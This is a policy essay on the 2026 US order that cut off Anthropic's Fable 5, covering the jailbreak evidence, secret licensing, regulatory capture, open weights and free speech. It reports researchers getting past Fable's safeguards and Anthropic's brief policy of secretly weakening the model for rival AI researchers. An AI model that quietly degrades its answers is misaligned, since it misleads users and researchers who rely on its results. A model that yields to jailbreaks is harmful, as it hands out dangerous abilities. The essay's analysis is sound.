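Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The table combines Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. A source close to the company said it had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected. |
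| 11 June | Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. |
| 12 June | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave it 90 minutes. At about 5:30 p.m. they sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched Fable off for everyone. |
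| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. |

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partial reopening included over 100 companies and federal agencies. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed, as conditions for ending the controls, to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these conditions or circumstances changed.

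### The evidence behind the order

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so officials feared that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have Mythos's hacking abilities. The fear was reasonable, but Amazon's report was weak evidence for it. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. If she is right, the behavior Amazon reported added almost no risk.

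Officials saw it differently. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* also reported that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards within hours and came close to a universal jailbreak within days. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once, whereas Amazon's jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic replied that nobody had completed a universal jailbreak, and that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. It argued that if a narrow gap were enough to recall a model, hardly any company could release a new one.

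Critics had a stronger case against the procedure. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that set out a fair and transparent process. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that officials most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar every foreign national from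 a product.

Anthropic eventually trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A few days of technical discussion might have produced the same filter without cutting off Fable's users. Officials could answer that they had tried discussion and Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model in the meantime.

### Licensing without announced rules

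Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy. In late June, he argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the "voluntary" testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the officials running it. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Ball predicted officials would refuse every public release until they had a safety standard, and he doubted they could write a good one soon. They had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and much of its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work.

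Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the matter. But an administration official confirmed the main point to Axios, saying that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The executive order's statement about licensing gave companies little protection, because the June restrictions probably rested on a different law. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

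Ball's prediction was too pessimistic. Officials approved Fable within days and GPT-5.6 in July, but they didn't publish a standard, so the next developer knew that approval was possible but not how to get it. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, reports that the White House later declined to publish its framework for access to frontier models. He expects officials to use their early access to models to drag out testing, even where they have no legal power to refuse a release. He thinks companies will go along with this because they don't want to provoke another order like the one in June.

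People outside the United States had even less influence. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". European voters had no say in the decision, and neither did European companies that had built products on Fable.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some people suspected that the June order was punishment for an older dispute. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

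Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government made parallel designations under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company made this request on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

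The California ruling is the best evidence that officials might abuse control over access. A government that punishes a company for refusing to help with surveillance could also punish it by delaying its next model, and a delay is much harder to challenge than a public designation. There is less evidence that this happened in June, because officials soon put similar limits on OpenAI and lifted Anthropic's while the Pentagon dispute continued.

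The dispute also complicates the view that open weights protect citizens from the state. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it controlled the model. If it had published the weights, the military could have used them for surveillance without asking. The appeals court's reasoning is awkward for the government too. If a supplier's influence over its model is a danger, an army is safer running its own copy, and an open-weight model gives everyone else the same independence. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert similarly expects the government to want AI either under its own control or open, and he thinks open would be safer.

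### How a company can keep its lead

Three days before the shutdown, Anthropic had started placing hidden restrictions on its own customers' frontier AI research, which led to Howard's proposal about the top-ranked model. Under the original policy, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal processing or make small changes to the model itself. By contrast, someone who set off the biology or cybersecurity filters would see a notice that the older Opus 4.8 was answering instead.

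Lambert accepted the visible filters but called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports the more practical worry that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. A researcher who unknowingly tested a weakened version would publish wrong results that others would rely on. Goldman quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complaining that the limits would hinder AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

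Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, revised on 11 June, Anthropic's apps now visibly send such requests to an Opus model, and software developers receive a refusal with a reason. Public criticism led Anthropic to correct this decision much faster than a regulator probably would have, but only because the company had disclosed it, however obscurely.

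The restriction itself remained. Anthropic says it doesn't want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) thought it would be much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

Transformer notes that Anthropic's own researchers use these models to automate much of their work. Keeping the best model can widen a lab's lead. Suppose two labs start level and would work at the same speed without AI. The leader keeps its best model, which makes its researchers 50% faster, and sells its rival a weaker one, which makes the rival's researchers 20% faster. After a year, the leader has done research that would have taken 18 months without AI, and the rival has done 14.4 months' worth. The rival needs another three months to do as much. If the leader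 uses its extra progress to build a better model and keeps that one too, the difference in speed will also grow.

The effect is smaller if the rival has a good model of its own, or if both labs are short of computing power rather than researchers' time. In June, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. By November, AI's effect on that pace looked larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

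A company might restrict its best model because it fears a reckless rival, wants to keep its profits, or hopes a large lead will let it pause later to work on safety. Transformer quotes a comment that actions taken out of sincere concern about safety often look exactly like attempts to entrench one's power. It concludes that the more important question is who gets to decide. This seems right, since even a well-meaning company can be wrong about which rivals are reckless, and its leadership can change. But forcing companies to sell their best models to every competitor would also be risky, because some competitors may really be careless.

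### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. US airline regulation is a standard example. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled who could fly which routes and at what price. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and approved none. This protected the existing airlines from competition, and passengers paid more.

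A licensing authority for AI could be captured by the companies it regulates, as David Sacks suspects. The law professor Nita Farahany summarises an argument that policymakers don't understand the technology they are regulating. That makes capture more likely, because officials who lack expertise have to rely on outside experts, most of whom work for the companies.

The agreement that followed the June order shows signs of this. Anthropic promised computing power for government tests and staff to work alongside government evaluators. It is also writing a framework for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which it hopes will become the basis for industry-wide rules. These arrangements give evaluators access and knowledge they need. But the companies that will have to meet the standard are also writing it, and they may see their own methods as the only safe ones. For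 example, a rule that developers must fix a serious jailbreak immediately would suit a company with a closed model, but a developer of open weights could not comply.

The government did not serve Anthropic's interests in June, when it took the company's best products off the market. Another worry is that companies may use officials against one another. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI but is also one of its major investors, and nobody has shown that Amazon's warning had a commercial motive.

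The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to check how a rule would work, but not to dismiss every rule that a large company supports. Regulators should ask whether a small company could afford to comply, whether an open developer could meet the same safety goal by another method, and whether people with no product to sell helped write the standard. If developers can comply only by keeping the weights private, the regulator should have to show that the danger requires it.

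### Elite panic

The research on elite panic that Howard cites concerns another bias among officials. In *Elites and Panic*, Lee Clarke and Caron Chess (2008) use the term broadly to describe how people in power fear that the public will panic, and sometimes cause panic or panic themselves.

Since the 1950s, disaster researchers have repeatedly found that mass panic is rare and that victims often help one another. John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found many reports of people helping strangers and few of selfish behaviour. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans the same year, officials repeated rumours of murders among the thousands of people sheltering in the Superdome stadium. The mayor ordered police to stop rescuing people and deal with looters instead. Police officers shot and killed two unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge.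 The authorities later found that none of the six people who died at the stadium had been murdered.

This research describes what most people do when they face a visible danger together. It provides little evidence about how many people would misuse a powerful AI model, and the argument for restricting a model concerns the few who want to cause harm. If five people in a shelter of 5,000 are violent, the others can often handle them because they are present and can see what is happening. When someone uses an open-weight model at home to plan an attack, nobody else is there to see it and intervene.

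The findings are more relevant to what officials tell the public. If people usually respond sensibly to danger, governments have less reason to hide warnings about what a model can do. Farmers, hospital managers and software volunteers can't prepare for a danger nobody has told them about. Yet according to a June report in Transformer, the national cyber director had reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Fear of public panic is rarely a good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, though there can be other good reasons.

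The research is also a warning about how officials behave when alarmed. The 90-minute demand in June, on evidence that Anthropic could later match with much weaker models, looks more like panic among officials than among the public. Officials can also act too slowly, as many governments did during Covid. They need a procedure that lets them act quickly and then requires them to check whether they were right.

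### The power to publish

Open release also requires trusting a few decision-makers. When a developer's leaders publish a model's weights, they decide for everyone else, as Stability AI's did with Stable Diffusion. They can't undo the release, though Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points.

Officials may have been wrong to order Fable cut off in June, but they reversed the order after 18 days. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June and Amazon had then found a truly dangerous flaw in its safeguards, neither a recall nor a new filter would have helped.

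Publishing a model leaves its developer with less power afterwards. Moonshot's leaders made one enormous decision when they published Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can't now use the weights to punish a critic, raise a hospital's prices or secretly give a rival worse answers. A company or government that controls a closed model can do such things repeatedly for as long as people depend on it. People who mainly fear a single catastrophe should therefore worry more about careless publishers than about those who control closed models. The reverse is true for people who mainly fear oppression or favouritism.

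Gatekeepers also don't always undo their errors completely. Leicht observes that governments tend to retreat from their harshest restrictions, but that some effects remain each time. After June, a set of promises by Anthropic remained, as did Lutnick's power to reimpose the controls.

### Criteria, deadlines and auditors

Published criteria would limit both favouritism and panic. In its proposal for the industry, Anthropic suggests scoring a jailbreak on four points:

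1. how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different harmful tasks it works for;
3. how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
4. how easily other people can find it.

Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two points, because other models could do the same work and the technique unlocked only a narrow ability. It might score high on the third, since it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix it. People could still disagree about the total, but their disagreement would be about something specific. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft. A government could publish criteria like these and keep the test questions secret, so that developers would know the standard but couldn't train for the test. Under the executive order, by contrast, the process for setting the threshold is classified.

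A deadline for approving a model is useful only if missing it has a consequence. If officials miss it, the developer still cannot release the model unless the law treats silence as approval. That default is fairly safe for a closed model, because officials can still intervene later. For open weights, it could allow an irreversible release because an office was overworked, so it would be better to require officials either to refuse with reasons or to ask a judge for more time. Delay also matters to companies because, according to Ball, a frontier model earns back much of its cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day delay uses up about a quarter of it.

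Someone also has to check whether developers do what they promise. Ball proposes government-certified private auditors who would work inside the labs and test whether the labs follow their own safety plans. Private organisations could pay experts more than the government can and buy computing power faster. He thinks foreign governments might also trust them more than they would an American agency. The largest developers might need a certificate to operate, or get legal protection for having one.

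Ball admits that auditors would at first check companies against rules the companies wrote themselves, and he expects better standards to develop with experience. Strict auditors may also lose customers if developers choose and pay them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in 2000 from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

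METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what outside evaluators can do. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its research was speeding up, something outsiders could hardly have discovered on their own. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public therefore has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Giving a regulator or congressional committee the right to see the redacted evidence would reduce that problem.

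Leicht wants evaluators to check the government as well. If they become better at testing models than the NSA, he argues, intelligence agencies can no longer claim that only they have the necessary expertise. He would also keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and have Congress pass a law soon, even an imperfect one. In his view, laws passed during a crisis, such as the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, often give the executive more power.

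Companies need some of the same checks. They could be required to disclose every kind of request they restrict, tell users when a restriction applies, and let researchers appeal refusals to somebody outside the company. These requirements would have prevented the secrecy of Anthropic's first policy, but not the policy itself.

### Courts and free speech

Companies can normally ask a court to review an order they think is unlawful. Export controls are an exception, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency actions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, as Anthropic did successfully in California, but courts can be slow. That ruling came about six months after the designation, while the June controls lasted less than three weeks.

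Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens speech that the First Amendment protects. That protection would be especially important if officials had to approve a model before its release. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and are more suspicious of it than of punishment after publication.

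Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another, whereas weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against sharing dangerous weights would target what the weights can do, not anything they express. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights but probably does protect the algorithms behind them. They therefore expect courts to be tougher on a law that made AI research secret than on one that restricted the release of models.

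Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are models of expression and have a strong claim to count as nearly pure speech. The government would then need a compelling reason to restrict them and would have to restrict as little as possible. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) defends protection for what models write, arguing that government control over it would be worse. That argument is strong for political or medical questions but weaker for the weights of a model that can break into computers, since a government could restrict that model for reasons unrelated to any opinion it produces. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open weights.

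In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not courts eventually find that weights are speech. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court and prove that the law didn't protect it. Any ban before the court's decision had to be brief, and the decision had to come quickly.

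The encryption controls of the 1990s lacked such protections. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish his encryption code online. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled for him, partly because some licence decisions had no deadline and applicants could not get meaningful review in court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the decision never became a binding precedent.

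With *Freedman*'s protections in place, officials could still have cut off Fable on the evening of 12 June. But within days they would have had to show a judge the Amazon report, in private if necessary, and explain why a flaw that weaker models could also find justified shutting down Fable. The same procedure would suit a dangerous open model if the temporary ban began before publication. The procedure would not protect Anthropic's customers from Anthropic, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.
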